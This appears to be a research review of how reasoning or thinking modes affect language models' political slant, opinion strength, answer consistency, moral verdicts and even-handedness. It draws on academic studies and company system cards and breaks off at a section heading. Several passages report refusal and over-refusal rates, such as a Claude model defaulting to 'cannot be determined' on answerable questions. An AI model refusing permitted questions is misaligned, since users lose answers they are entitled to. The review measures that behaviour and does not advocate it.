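Berdoz and colleagues trained models to predict other people's opinions through reasoning and found that the models performed differently for the left and the right. On Smartvote, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model predicted left-wing people's answers clearly better than those of centrists and right-wingers. On Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, it did about equally well for the left and the center. For right-wing people on Smartvote and in an American election survey, supervised training alone worked better on average than any other method, including supervised training combined with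 reinforcement learning.

Berdoz and colleagues suggest that the models' own left lean may interfere, or that right-wing profiles may be harder to learn from survey answers. If the lean interferes, reasoning could carry a model's default politics into answers it is supposed to give on someone else's behalf. The scores don't show whether this happens, because they measure how often the model was wrong about a person, not whether its wrong answers were too far left.

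### What users see in different models

Rankings of different models provide much more data on political slant, but with much less control. Political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put questions on 30 political topics to 24 models and showed pairs of answers to 10,007 Americans. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they made 180,126 evaluations, and that Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned toward Democratic views.

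Perceived slant is a different measure from a position on a questionnaire. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes an Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty that readers saw as left-leaning. The model argued for abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and it didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model instructed to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. Reasoning could change how slanted an answer seems by changing which arguments it includes, even if the model would still pick the same side when forced to choose.

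Reasoning-trained models received very different slant ratings. OpenAI's o3, which the company called its "most powerful reasoning model" (Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*), had an average slant of −0.17, where negative numbers mean a lean toward Democratic views. People saw a left slant on 27 topics and no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also reasons before it answers, had the least slant of any model. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives its average as −0.02, with a left slant on six topics, a right slant on three and none on 21. If reasoning moves models left, the effect was too small to prevent Gemini from being rated close to neutral.

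Comparing o3 with an ordinary OpenAI model, on the same questions and with the same raters, would be more informative. The study's company averages can't provide that comparison because they pool each company's models, but they do show that perceived slant differs greatly between companies. Harrison reports that OpenAI's models had four times the perceived slant of Google's, and that xAI's had the second highest. The averages for Google and DeepSeek were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

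Even a clear gap between o3 and an ordinary OpenAI model could come from other differences in their training, as with DeepSeek's R1 and V3. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a short instruction to be neutral noticeably reduced models' perceived left slant. If a prompt alone can do that, differences in how companies train their models to handle politics could easily hide an effect of reasoning or be mistaken for one.

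The rankings also change as companies release new models. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that in a later round covering models released by late summer 2025, people rated xAI's Grok as the most left-leaning. OpenAI's models had previously ranked furthest left. Gemini was the only major model without a noticeable left slant. A Washington Post test of six newer models again found a wide gap between companies. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time. GPT-5.5 can run with its reasoning on or off, so a single figure for the model doesn't show how reasoning affects its answers.

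A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* raised another objection to the Post's method. A model could mention arguments from both sides every time and still pick the left-wing policy whenever asked to choose. It would look balanced in the Post's test but score far to the left on the Political Compass.

### Moral judgments with and without reasoning

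Reasoning might also change the values that a model applies, with uncertain effects on its politics. *Assessing Behavioral Effects of Reasoning (or the lack of) in LLMs* (2025) compared fast, intuition-like answers with explicit reasoning on taboo dilemmas, conflicts between principles for AI, and trolley problems, in which a person can save several people by causing the death of one. Models without reasoning stayed closer to human intuitions, while those with reasoning tended to favor choices based on results or rules and sometimes overrode autonomy and privacy.

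Consequentialist and rule-based reasoning can each support positions on the left or the right. A consequentialist can support a higher minimum wage because it raises incomes or oppose it because it may cost jobs. A person who reasons from rules can start from property rights or from equal treatment. Less concern for privacy could make a model look more authoritarian on the Political Compass, the opposite of the Qwen models' average shift on the social axis. The study is evidence that reasoning can change which considerations a model favors in a dilemma, but it gives no grounds for predicting a move toward one party.

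A later experiment with tighter controls found much smaller changes. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) tested five models on 100 scenarios, from trolley problems to predictive policing and encryption backdoors. Each model answered every scenario three times with thinking on and three times with thinking off, using the same weights. Models had to give their verdict before explaining it, so with thinking off they wrote no argument before the verdict. This makes the experiment a more direct test of reasoning before answering than the Qwen comparison. Gemini's "off" condition was minimal thinking, its lowest setting.

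The majority verdict changed on 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes are probably noise, since the three answers within a single mode disagreed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios. The models changed the ethical theory they cited more often than their verdicts, on 9% to 19% of scenarios. DeepSeek moved slightly toward utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that aims at the greatest overall welfare. GPT-5.5 cited both utilitarianism and duty-based ethics a little more often, and the other three models barely moved. Madur treats these shifts as suggestive at most, because each rests on only three answers per scenario.

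The average amount of reasoning per answer also varied widely, from 33 tokens for Claude, about a sentence or two, to 2,639 for Qwen3.5. Claude's stable verdicts are therefore weak evidence about the effect of long reasoning. The two models that reasoned most, Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek, also changed the most verdicts. But Gemini changed only 1% of its verdicts with 532 tokens, while GPT-5.5 changed 6% with 84, so length alone does not explain how often the models changed their verdicts.

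Madur's results also raise the possibility that reasoning draws different models toward the same answers, which would move a model left or right depending on where it started. Across all 100 scenarios, a standard measure of agreement among the five models hardly changed with thinking on, from 0.78 to 0.79. On the 21 scenarios where the models had disagreed with thinking off, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10. However, Madur picked out those scenarios because of that disagreement, so some increase was likely on any second run.

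## Whether reasoning makes stated opinions stronger or less consistent

Reasoning can change how firmly or consistently a model answers without changing which side of an issue it takes. Kour and colleagues at IBM Research presented the fullest test of this at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025. When a prompt told ten models to reason, their average strength of opinion barely rose, but the models became more alike. Some that had given guarded answers took firmer positions, and those with the strongest opinions became milder. Nearly all also answered slightly less consistently when asked the same question again. Most of the models date from 2024, and all reasoned only because a prompt told them to, so these results are early. Some later results from reasoning-trained models suggest the opposite.

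### The survey and its scores

The survey has 401 questions on 20 topics, with 12 to 38 questions per topic. Fourteen topics have two opposing sides, such as socialism and capitalism. The other six cover global conflicts and personal preferences, including sports, careers and famous people. Kour and colleagues asked each model every question five times under each of the three prompts, which produced about 2,000 answers per model for each prompt.

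Llama 3.3 70B, one of the ten models, drafted the questions. The researchers edited them and checked the scoring, but no survey experts or human respondents tested the questions for balance or clarity. The researchers therefore advise using the scores to compare the models, not as absolute measures.

With direct answers, the models took strong, consistent positions on women's rights, LGBTQ+ inclusion and the environment, and stayed near neutral on religion and individualism. On free speech and competition, they took strong positions on both sides. Most models leaned toward progressive and collectivist views, and newer versions leaned further that way than older ones under all three prompts. When the researchers asked outright which side they favored, the models described themselves as more neutral than their answers had been.

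Each cell below gives the scores for direct answers, reasoning and self-reflection, in that order. The models are listed from the strongest direct answers to the mildest. The paper reports the figures for each model but not the averages in the last row, which are simple means of the ten rows above.

| Model | Strength | Repeat reliability | Topical consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 → 0.69 → 0.66 | 0.99 → 0.96 → 0.93 | 0.36 → 0.45 → 0.47 |
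| Granite 3.2 8B | 0.69 → 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.91 → 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.42 → 0.51 → 0.53 |
| DeepSeek 3 | 0.65 → 0.62 → 0.59 | 0.91 → 0.90 → 0.91 | 0.45 → 0.48 → 0.52 |
| Mistral Large | 0.55 → 0.57 → 0.56 | 0.93 → 0.91 → 0.89 | 0.56 → 0.56 → 0.58 |
| DeepSeek 2.5 | 0.51 → 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.89 → 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.57 → 0.57 → 0.62 |
| Granite 3 8B | 0.47 → 0.49 → 0.49 | 0.89 → 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.56 → 0.57 → 0.58 |
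| GPT-4o | 0.45 → 0.64 → 0.62 | 0.92 → 0.90 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.49 → 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.43 → 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.92 → 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.50 → 0.51 → 0.56 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.43 → 0.44 → 0.41 | 0.92 → 0.89 → 0.82 | 0.61 → 0.59 → 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.36 → 0.54 → 0.51 | 0.95 → 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.58 → 0.57 → 0.61 |
| Average | 0.53 → 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.92 → 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.52 → 0.53 → 0.56 |

The strength score covers all 20 topics and the reliability score covers all 401 questions, so about 30% of each score comes from the six topics without opposing sides. The topical consistency score covers only the other 14 topics.

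### Stronger opinions in some models, milder ones in others

Reasoning made stated opinions stronger in six models and weaker in four, but in five of the ten the change was 0.03 or less. Strength rose by 0.14 to 0.19 in GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, and fell by 0.12 in Granite 3.2 and 0.10 in Llama 3.3 70B. These changes reduced the standard deviation of strength between models from about 0.13 to 0.07, although the average hardly moved. A study of only one model could therefore have found that reasoning moderates opinions, as in Llama 3.3 70B, or that it strengthens them, as in Qwen 2.5.

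Some of the hardening occurs because the score counts refusals as neutral, and the GPT models refused most often under the direct prompt and much less often under the other two. In the breakdown by topic, GPT-4 Turbo took a position on only 9% of its attempts at the abortion questions, and those answers averaged the strongest possible pro-choice score, a strength of 1. Counting its refusals as zero would reduce its strength on abortion to 0.09.

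GPT-4 Turbo took a position about 59% of the time across all 20 topics in that breakdown. The breakdown does not specify which prompt was used, but the many refusals match the direct prompt. If it does cover direct answers, the overall strength of 0.43 corresponds to about 0.72 for the answers GPT-4 Turbo actually gave (0.43 / 0.59). With reasoning, the overall strength was 0.57. Unless the model still refused more than about a fifth of the time, the positions it took with reasoning were milder, and its overall score would have risen because it answered more questions, not because it held firmer views.

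In the same breakdown, Qwen 2.5 took a position or chose "neutral" in about 97% of cases, so refusals cannot explain why the strength of its stated opinions rose from 0.36 to 0.54. Reasoning must have shifted some of its answers from neutral to a position, or from a mild position to a stronger one.

The prompts may also have made the models' opinions more similar in strength. The worked example in the reasoning prompt settled on a mild answer, a slight tax increase. If models copied this pattern and chose "agree" or "disagree" more often, the strength of their opinions would move toward 0.5, the value of a mild answer, whether it started above or below. But copying is not the whole explanation, because the example in the self-reflection prompt moved to the strongest option, yet average strength fell slightly under that prompt.

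Differences between versions of a model were sometimes larger than the effect of reasoning. Under the direct prompt, DeepSeek 3 scored 0.14 higher on strength than DeepSeek 2.5, and Granite 3.2 scored 0.22 higher than Granite 3. With reasoning, the Granite gap shrank to 0.08. Kour and colleagues conclude that newer models take stronger and less consistent positions. Their Llama comparison supports this only weakly, because the newer model is also more than twenty times larger.

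### Why topical consistency rose

The two models whose answers softened most, Granite 3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, also gained most in topical consistency, by 0.09 each. The consistency formula alone would produce such a link, because if every answer moves toward neutral by the same proportion, the spread between answers shrinks by that proportion too.

In Llama 3.3 70B, strength fell by 13% and the spread between answers (one minus topical consistency) fell by 14%. In Granite 3.2, they fell by 17% and 16%. Both models scored about as they would have if they had kept the same mixture of positions but stated each one more mildly. This is only approximate evidence because the two scores cover different sets of topics.

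Self-reflection raised topical consistency above the level reached with reasoning in all ten models. In GPT-4 Turbo it rose by 0.05 while strength also rose, so milder answers cannot explain the increase in that model. Another artifact could contribute, because the formula averages the five repeats of each question before comparing questions. Suppose a model answers +1 five times to one question and −1 five times to another on the same topic. Its topical consistency is 0 and its repeat reliability is 1. If one of the five answers to each question changes sign, the averages become +0.6 and −0.6. Topical consistency then rises to 0.4 only because repeat reliability has fallen to 0.6.

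Average topical consistency rose by 0.03 from reasoning to self-reflection, while average reliability fell by 0.02. Much of this small gain could therefore come from noisier answers, so the study is weak evidence that reflection made the models' views more coherent.

### Less similar answers on repeated runs

Reliability fell with reasoning in nine of the ten models. If each model were equally likely to go up or down, at least nine would move in the same direction about 2% of the time. That figure assumes the models are independent, which is not fully true because several come from the same companies. The fall is the most uniform effect of reasoning in the study, but it is small. Two direct answers to the same question differed by an average of about 0.3 steps on the five-point scale, two reasoned answers by 0.4, and two answers after self-reflection by almost 0.5.

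Reliability fell in models whose opinions softened as well as in those whose opinions hardened, so stronger opinions are not the cause. Kour and colleagues also found no consistent increase in refusals or unusable replies. However, a decrease in refusals can lower reliability too. A model that refuses a question five times is perfectly reliable, but if reasoning leads it to answer, its answers can differ. This could have contributed to the drop in the GPT models, but not in models such as Qwen 2.5 that seldom refused.

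The researchers suggest two other causes but tested neither. Reasoning may bring out conflicts that unsettle the answer, or it may take a different path on each run. The self-reflection results are particularly hard to interpret because the prompt contains the model's earlier reply. If each repeat started from its own earlier reply, the five prompts were not identical, and differences from the first round could carry over into the second.

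Some of the changes after reasoning also have little to do with politics. Llama 3.3 70B first wrote that it was extremely concerned about AI systems using its personal data. It then reasoned that it is a machine with no personal data and answered "not at all concerned". The survey scores this as a move from caution about AI to optimism. The same model reversed its answer on whether climate change would affect its life, reasoning that it has no physical presence. If a model answers as a person on some runs and as a machine on others, its reliability falls even though its view of policy has not changed.

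Reliability was also notably low in some models on global conflicts, career preferences and lifestyle preferences, none of which is among the fourteen two-sided topics. The overall scores do not show how much of the decline came from political questions.

### Why thinking mode can narrow one kind of variation

In the Qwen 3 experiment by Debevc and colleagues, political scores varied less from prompt to prompt with thinking on, most clearly on the social axis. This need not contradict the fall in reliability that Kour and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different kinds of variation. Kour and colleagues repeated each question with the same wording, so their reliability score reflects differences between runs. Debevc and colleagues ran each version of the prompt only once, so their spread reflects differences between prompts as well as between runs.

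The combined spread across prompts and runs can shrink even if differences between runs grow. Suppose the variance of the social score is 100 with thinking off, with 90 from differences between prompts and 10 from differences between runs. The median ratio of standard deviations on that axis was 0.56, which would bring the variance with thinking on down to about 31 (0.56² × 100). If 11 of that came from prompts and 20 from runs, the model would be much less sensitive to wording but also less repeatable.

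The two studies also scored answers at different levels. Reliability compares single answers, while the social score adds up 43 of them. If each of the 43 answers moves one step left or right at random, most of the moves cancel, and the total typically changes by about 6.6 steps (the square root of 43). If a new wording moves all 43 answers one step in the same direction, the total changes by 43 steps. A compass score therefore responds far more to shared shifts than to random ones, so a model can answer individual questions inconsistently and still have a steady overall score.

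Some of the prompts used by Debevc and colleagues asked for a short reply, some for explicit reasoning, and some for neither, so the amount of written reasoning probably varied a good deal between prompts when thinking was off. With thinking on, the model could reason at length before any of these replies, and this more uniform treatment may explain part of the narrower spread.

The other major difference is training. The Qwen 3 models had been trained to reason, while the models in the IBM study mostly followed an instruction to explain themselves. Training that rewards right answers, whatever the reasoning, might teach a model to reach the same conclusion through different reasoning, and this might carry over to political questions, though neither study tests that.

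### Repeated answers from newer models

Moral dilemmas provide some evidence that trained reasoning makes choices more repeatable. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models to rate the two courses of action in a dilemma and separately to choose between them. Leaving aside the effect of how the question is framed, he modeled the choice as:

P(choose a course) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s))

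Here θ is the model's preference for that course according to its ratings, from −1 to 1, and s sets how sharply the choice follows the ratings, so that when s is small, even a slight preference leads to nearly the same choice every time. Turning thinking on lowered s from 0.270 to 0.145 in Qwen3.6-35B and from 0.295 to 0.129 in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. For a mild preference of θ = 0.2, the drop in the Qwen model raises the chance of choosing the preferred course from 68% to 80%. Two runs would agree 68% of the time, up from 56%, even though the underlying preference is the same.

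The effect on prompt sensitivity was less uniform. Huang measured how much a model's ratings differed between equivalent forms of the same question. With thinking on, this spread fell from 0.40 to 0.18 in the Qwen model and stayed flat in Nemotron. The Qwen model's ratings barely varied within a single form, so a test that used only one form would have missed its sensitivity to wording.

Huang also asked ten newer commercial models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such a strong bias toward the word "no" and its position in the list that the two questions gave nearly opposite verdicts. This bias measured 0.91 out of 1, and reasoning reduced it by 0.70, although fewer than half of the planned comparisons with thinking off were usable. In GPT-5.4 mini, the same bias rose from almost zero without reasoning to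 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort.

*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) found that the effect of reasoning on consistency may depend on the question. The study sampled four OpenAI models 100 times per prompt. On the standard trolley problem, reasoning models gave the same kind of answer under more versions of the prompt than models without reasoning did. On the footbridge dilemma, where saving five people means pushing one to their death, reasoning models chose the utilitarian option in 43% to 71% of runs on prompts that described the scene, while the models without reasoning almost never did. Two runs of a reasoning model on the same prompt would therefore agree only about 50% to 59% of the time. This shows that reasoning does not guarantee a repeatable answer to a hard question, although training could account for the contrast between the two groups because they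 were different models.

Madur tested five models with thinking on and off and found almost no change in sensitivity to rewording. Each model gave matching verdicts on nine or ten of ten reworded pairs in both modes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 went from ten to nine with thinking on. Changing a person's nationality, race or other characteristics affected verdicts more than rewording did. DeepSeek's verdict depended on such details in three of ten cases with thinking off and in one with thinking on. GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5 went from two cases to one, and the other two models stayed at one. Each test had only ten cases, so a single changed verdict moves a score by a tenth.

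Political evidence on reasoning-trained models is scarcer. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 disputed issues, most of them international, and worded each issue three ways. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini took opposing or unclear positions across the wordings on three issues, as many as the non-reasoning GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did so on one issue each. The researchers ran each wording only once, at a temperature of 0.9, so some of these inconsistencies may come from random variation between runs.

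Current models also vary widely in how consistently they repeat their own answers, for reasons that may have nothing to do with thinking. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) ran the same judgments about persuasive replies three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer all three times in 89.8% of cases and MiniMax-M2.5 in 58.5%. The study did not compare thinking on with thinking off. Because models differ this much, such a comparison has to be made within one model.

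Greater variation can also be desirable. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), models predicted the survey answers of many people. Turning thinking on raised the variance of Gemma 4's predictions from 0.83 to 0.93 of the target level and hardly changed their accuracy. The predictions differed more from person to person, which does not mean the model was less consistent.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

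To find out whether the two consistency results differ because of measurement or training, researchers would need to vary wording and repetition separately. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) provides a template. It divides the variation in a model's political answers into the part due to the issue, the part due to rewording and the part left over when the same prompt runs again. With R runs of each wording, the last two parts for a single question are:

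- run variance W = the average variance among runs of the same wording
- wording variance B = the variance of the wordings' average answers − W/R

The subtraction is necessary because an average of R runs still contains some random variation.

Asking 60 political questions in 20 wordings, ten times each with thinking on and ten times with it off, would require 24,000 replies per model. That is feasible, since Huang collected 1.35 million. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) used a similar design for moral judgments in healthcare, testing seven models with thinking on and off in ten independent sessions per condition. All the runs should take place within a short period, because a provider may change the model between them. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) repeated its questions after three to four weeks, which is long enough for such a change. Huang observed a change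 in behavior under an unchanged model name.

The experiment should include an ordinary model that reasons when prompted and a reasoning-trained model tested with thinking off, with thinking on, and with thinking off but a prompt to reason. Sampling settings and worked examples should stay the same throughout. If the two earlier studies disagree only because they measured different things, reasoning should raise W and lower B in both models. If training is responsible, W should rise when the ordinary model reasons and fall when the reasoning-trained model uses its thinking mode. The third condition would show whether a prompt alone makes the reasoning-trained model as stable as its thinking mode does.

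Researchers would also have to check that the amount of reasoning differs between conditions. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models with thinking turned off often reason in their visible reply instead, more so on open-ended questions than on multiple choice. Models can also skip reasoning when it is turned on. In Huang's data, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens on 99.1% of calls at low effort. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) controlled the amount more directly by giving one model an empty reasoning block, a single sentence of reasoning, its normal reasoning, or an extended version in which the word "wait" prompted it to continue.

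Each run needs a new chain of thought. Generating one chain and reading off the probabilities of the possible answers would take less compute, but the model may have settled on an answer by the end of the chain. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, found this in Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Uncertainty in the model's final answer no longer helped to predict its errors, while uncertainty in the chain still did. On a political question, a single chain could likewise make a model look certain of a position that its next chain would reverse.

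## Whether reasoning adds hedging, balance or refusals in open-ended answers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a safety report published with the model, provides the best evidence that reasoning makes open-ended political answers more balanced. Three Claude models treated opposed political requests more equally with thinking on than with thinking off. But Anthropic found no significant improvement in a 2025 run of the same test. The company also designed the test and graded it with its own models.

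There is less evidence on refusals. The closest study uses harmful requests, not political ones. It found that the content of a model's reasoning often determines whether it refuses, but it did not test whether models refuse more often when they reason.

### Four behaviors that can occur separately

A cautious answer may contain a qualified claim, arguments for both sides, a neutral choice or a refusal. Each can occur without the others, as in these answers to "Should the government raise the minimum wage?"

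| Behavior | Example |
|---|---|
| Qualifying a claim | "Probably yes, at least in cities where rents are high." |
| Presenting both sides | "Supporters say it lifts low incomes. Opponents say it costs jobs. I would raise it." |
| Choosing a neutral option | "Neither agree nor disagree." |
| Refusing | "I don't answer political questions." |

The qualified answer includes no argument against the policy. The answer that presents both sides takes a firm position, and the neutral one contains no arguments.

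An answer can also mention both sides and still lean toward one, as in "Research shows that increases lift families out of poverty and cost few jobs. Some business owners disagree." This answer states no position, but it gives evidence for only one side. It would count as balanced on a test that checks whether both sides appear, but not on one that compares how well the answer supports each side.

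In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) give each answer one of six labels: only positive about an issue, mostly positive, neutral, mostly negative, only negative, or refusal. These labels separate hedged positions from neutral ones, and both from refusals. The strength score used by Kour and colleagues counts refusals as neutral. However, Lim and Röttger's neutral label covers both careful accounts of two sides and vague, noncommittal replies.

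These behaviors can diverge widely within one model, as they did in Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tested it on questions about social stereotypes, some of which came with a passage that gave the answer. With thinking off, the model got 72.1% of the questions with such a passage right, and in about 97% of its errors it chose "cannot be determined". Anthropic calls these errors "over-refusal", although the model did choose one of the options offered. On political requests, averaged over thinking on and off, the model refused less often than the two other Claude models it was compared with. A study that merged neutral choices with refusals could therefore describe it as either unusually reluctant or unusually willing to answer, depending on the questions.

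### Opposed requests to the same model

For Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. The two requests in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposing political sides. Some ask for a persuasive essay, others for a funny story, a review of the evidence or an opinion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded the replies on three measures:

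- even-handedness: whether both requests got equally helpful, deep and well-supported replies
- opposing perspectives: whether a reply acknowledged the other side through counterarguments, caveats or uncertainty
- refusals: whether the model declined to help

A model that writes equally forceful one-sided essays for two opposing positions is even-handed, but it doesn't acknowledge opposing perspectives in either essay. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% on even-handedness and 46% on opposing perspectives, so many of its replies argued one side without mentioning the other.

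Anthropic tested its own models with extended thinking, its name for a thinking mode, on and off, and "did not find that extended thinking on significantly improved the results". This compares the same models directly, but there was little room for improvement. Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, falling short on about 68 prompt pairs. Fixing a fifth of those would have raised the score by one point, but a difference would have to reach about 1.6 points to be significant at the 5% level, treating the pairs and the two runs as independent. The result makes a large gain in even-handedness unlikely but is compatible with a small one.

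The test's main results compare models from five companies, but the models ran with different settings, so the results can't show the effect of reasoning.

| Model | Reasoning setting | Company's system prompt | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | lowest available | no | 97% |
| Grok 4 | on | yes | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | off | yes | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | off | yes | 94% |
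| GPT-5 | low | no | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | no thinking mode | yes | 66% |

A system prompt is the instructions that a company places before every conversation. Claude's includes an instruction to give balanced information on political questions, and Anthropic found that system prompts can noticeably change even-handedness. The two highest scores belong to models that reasoned at least a little, but GPT-5 also reasoned and scored below both Claude models, which did not reason. The six models differ in training, system prompt and reasoning, so almost any pattern in the table has several possible explanations.

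Graders' scores agreed least on opposing perspectives, the measure closest to hedging. When Anthropic compared the scores Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 gave as graders, the correlation across models was 0.76 for opposing perspectives, compared with 0.86 for even-handedness and 0.82 for refusals. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes one source of disagreement on even-handedness: GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies as even-handed when one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If thinking led a model to give more such replies, its even-handedness score could rise under one grader and fall under another.

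### What the 2026 system cards add

Anthropic has repeated the paired test for later models, but the results don't always allow a comparison between thinking on and thinking off. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives results for four models with thinking off. Opus 4.6 scored 98.2% on even-handedness, so thinking could raise its score by at most 1.8 points.

The same table also shows how much scores can change while thinking stays off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 26.2% of its replies, compared with 35% in the 2025 report. Its even-handedness score was about 94% in both reports. The model, the grader and the thinking setting were the same, so the drop must come from a new system prompt, a change to the test's software or chance. Readers could easily mistake a similar change between two releases for an effect of reasoning.

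The Sonnet 5 card, from June 2026, is the first of these reports to find a benefit from thinking. Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of one another on even-handedness, and all three did better with extended thinking on. Both settings used the company's system prompt. Three models from one developer are weak evidence by themselves, because all three would move in the same direction by chance one time in four. Still, the finding is consistent with the 2025 result if the benefit is real but small.

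Reasoning might help because the model receives each request without the opposing one, so it can treat the two equally only by applying the same standard to both. Reasoning in writing lets it recall the instruction to be even-handed or work out how it would answer someone on the other side. Anthropic has not reported whether Claude's reasoning on these requests includes these steps.

Results for the next model suggest that training can provide some of the same benefit as thinking. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was more even-handed than Opus 4.8, especially without a system prompt, and that most of this improvement came from the runs with thinking off. So if thinking made Opus 4.8 more even-handed without a system prompt, as it did with one, it helped Opus 5 less.

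Most of the gains came on requests to argue for a position, such as persuasive essays. Opus 4.8 had been more likely to develop one side's case more fully, or to attach a disclaimer to only one side's essay. More hedging can therefore make a model less even-handed if it hedges only when writing for one side.

Differences between model versions are also large. On Anthropic's website and app, which use its system prompt, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing perspectives in 75.8% of replies, against 59.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, both without a system prompt. Even-handedness rose from 94.9% to 98.3% and refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%, so the newer model did not become more balanced by declining to answer. Changes in training between versions could account for all of these differences.

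### OpenAI's scores for reasoning and non-reasoning models

In OpenAI's bias test, the reasoning model o3 did worse than the ordinary model GPT-4o, which might mean that reasoning makes political answers worse. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal wording through a neutral one to a charged conservative one. A grading model scores each reply from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The score for o3 was 0.138, which is 29% higher than GPT-4o's 0.107.

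The score only partly measures hedging and balance. It penalizes personal opinions, unequal coverage and escalation of a user's language, but also dismissing a user's view and refusing a political question without a good reason. The higher total for o3 therefore doesn't show whether it gave more opinions, covered the sides less equally or refused more. OpenAI found that refusals and dismissals were rare across its models, so they are unlikely to explain much of the gap. The two models differ in training as well as in reasoning.

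Both versions of GPT-5 showed a 30% improvement in political bias. The thinking version's improvement on GPT-4o is evidence that reasoning does not inevitably increase bias. The improvement more likely came from a change in how OpenAI trained its models to answer political questions.

GPT-5 thinking and GPT-5 instant could still score differently. If GPT-5 thinking scored 30% lower than o3, and GPT-5 instant 30% lower than GPT-4o, their scores would be about 0.097 and 0.075. Both would have improved, but the reasoning version would still score 29% higher. If both were 30% below the same earlier score, they would score the same. OpenAI also lists the two as separate models, so a remaining difference could come from training.

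OpenAI wrote the questions, scoring rules and reference answers, and used GPT-5 thinking as the grader. The models with the best scores were also GPT-5 models. A grader trained toward the same idea of objectivity as the models it grades could favor answers in a familiar style, even if people on one side of politics would find them slanted. OpenAI checked the grader against its reference answers, but these come from the same idea of objectivity, so the check cannot detect a slant in that idea.

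This problem matters more for comparing companies than for comparing thinking on with thinking off. A grader biased toward Claude's style will probably raise Claude's score in both settings. It would distort the on/off comparison only if thinking also changed something that affects the grader's scores, such as length or tone. A stronger test would use graders from several companies and a sample of ratings from people on both the left and the right. Human ratings vary too. In a similar test by Anthropic, human graders agreed on 85% of pairs, while Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92%.

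### What current models do in a short answer

The Washington Post's test in June 2026 gives an outside picture of how often current models present both sides. AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) describes the setup. The newspaper sent political questions to six models through the companies' programming interfaces, without any information about the user, and limited each answer to 30 words. According to The Decoder, these shares of answers contained only left-leaning arguments:

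| Model | Only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Opus 4.8 gave both sides in the other 57% of its answers. Grok gave more answers with only right-leaning arguments than any other model did, but it gave even more with only left-leaning arguments. Arya is unusual because Gab, a right-wing platform, says it built the model on conservative principles.

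The 30-word limit probably reduces balance, because a model that would normally write a paragraph for each side may keep only one. Balance is still possible within the limit, since Gemini nearly always presented both sides. But the test may miss a benefit of reasoning, because a model could consider several arguments at length and then have room for only one in its reply.

Opus 4.8 also shows that a model can be even-handed in Anthropic's sense without reliably giving balanced answers. It scores highly when Anthropic asks it to help each side in turn, but when the Post asked it political questions directly, more than two-fifths of its answers gave only the left's arguments. Helping a conservative write a good essay is a different task from mentioning conservative arguments unprompted. Evidence that thinking improves the paired score therefore does not show that thinking would change answers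 to direct questions like the Post's.

Answers can also be one-sided for different reasons on different questions. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so an answer that omits them is not necessarily biased. On such a question, reasoning might make an answer more accurate but less balanced by the Post's count.

### How reasoning can settle whether a model refuses

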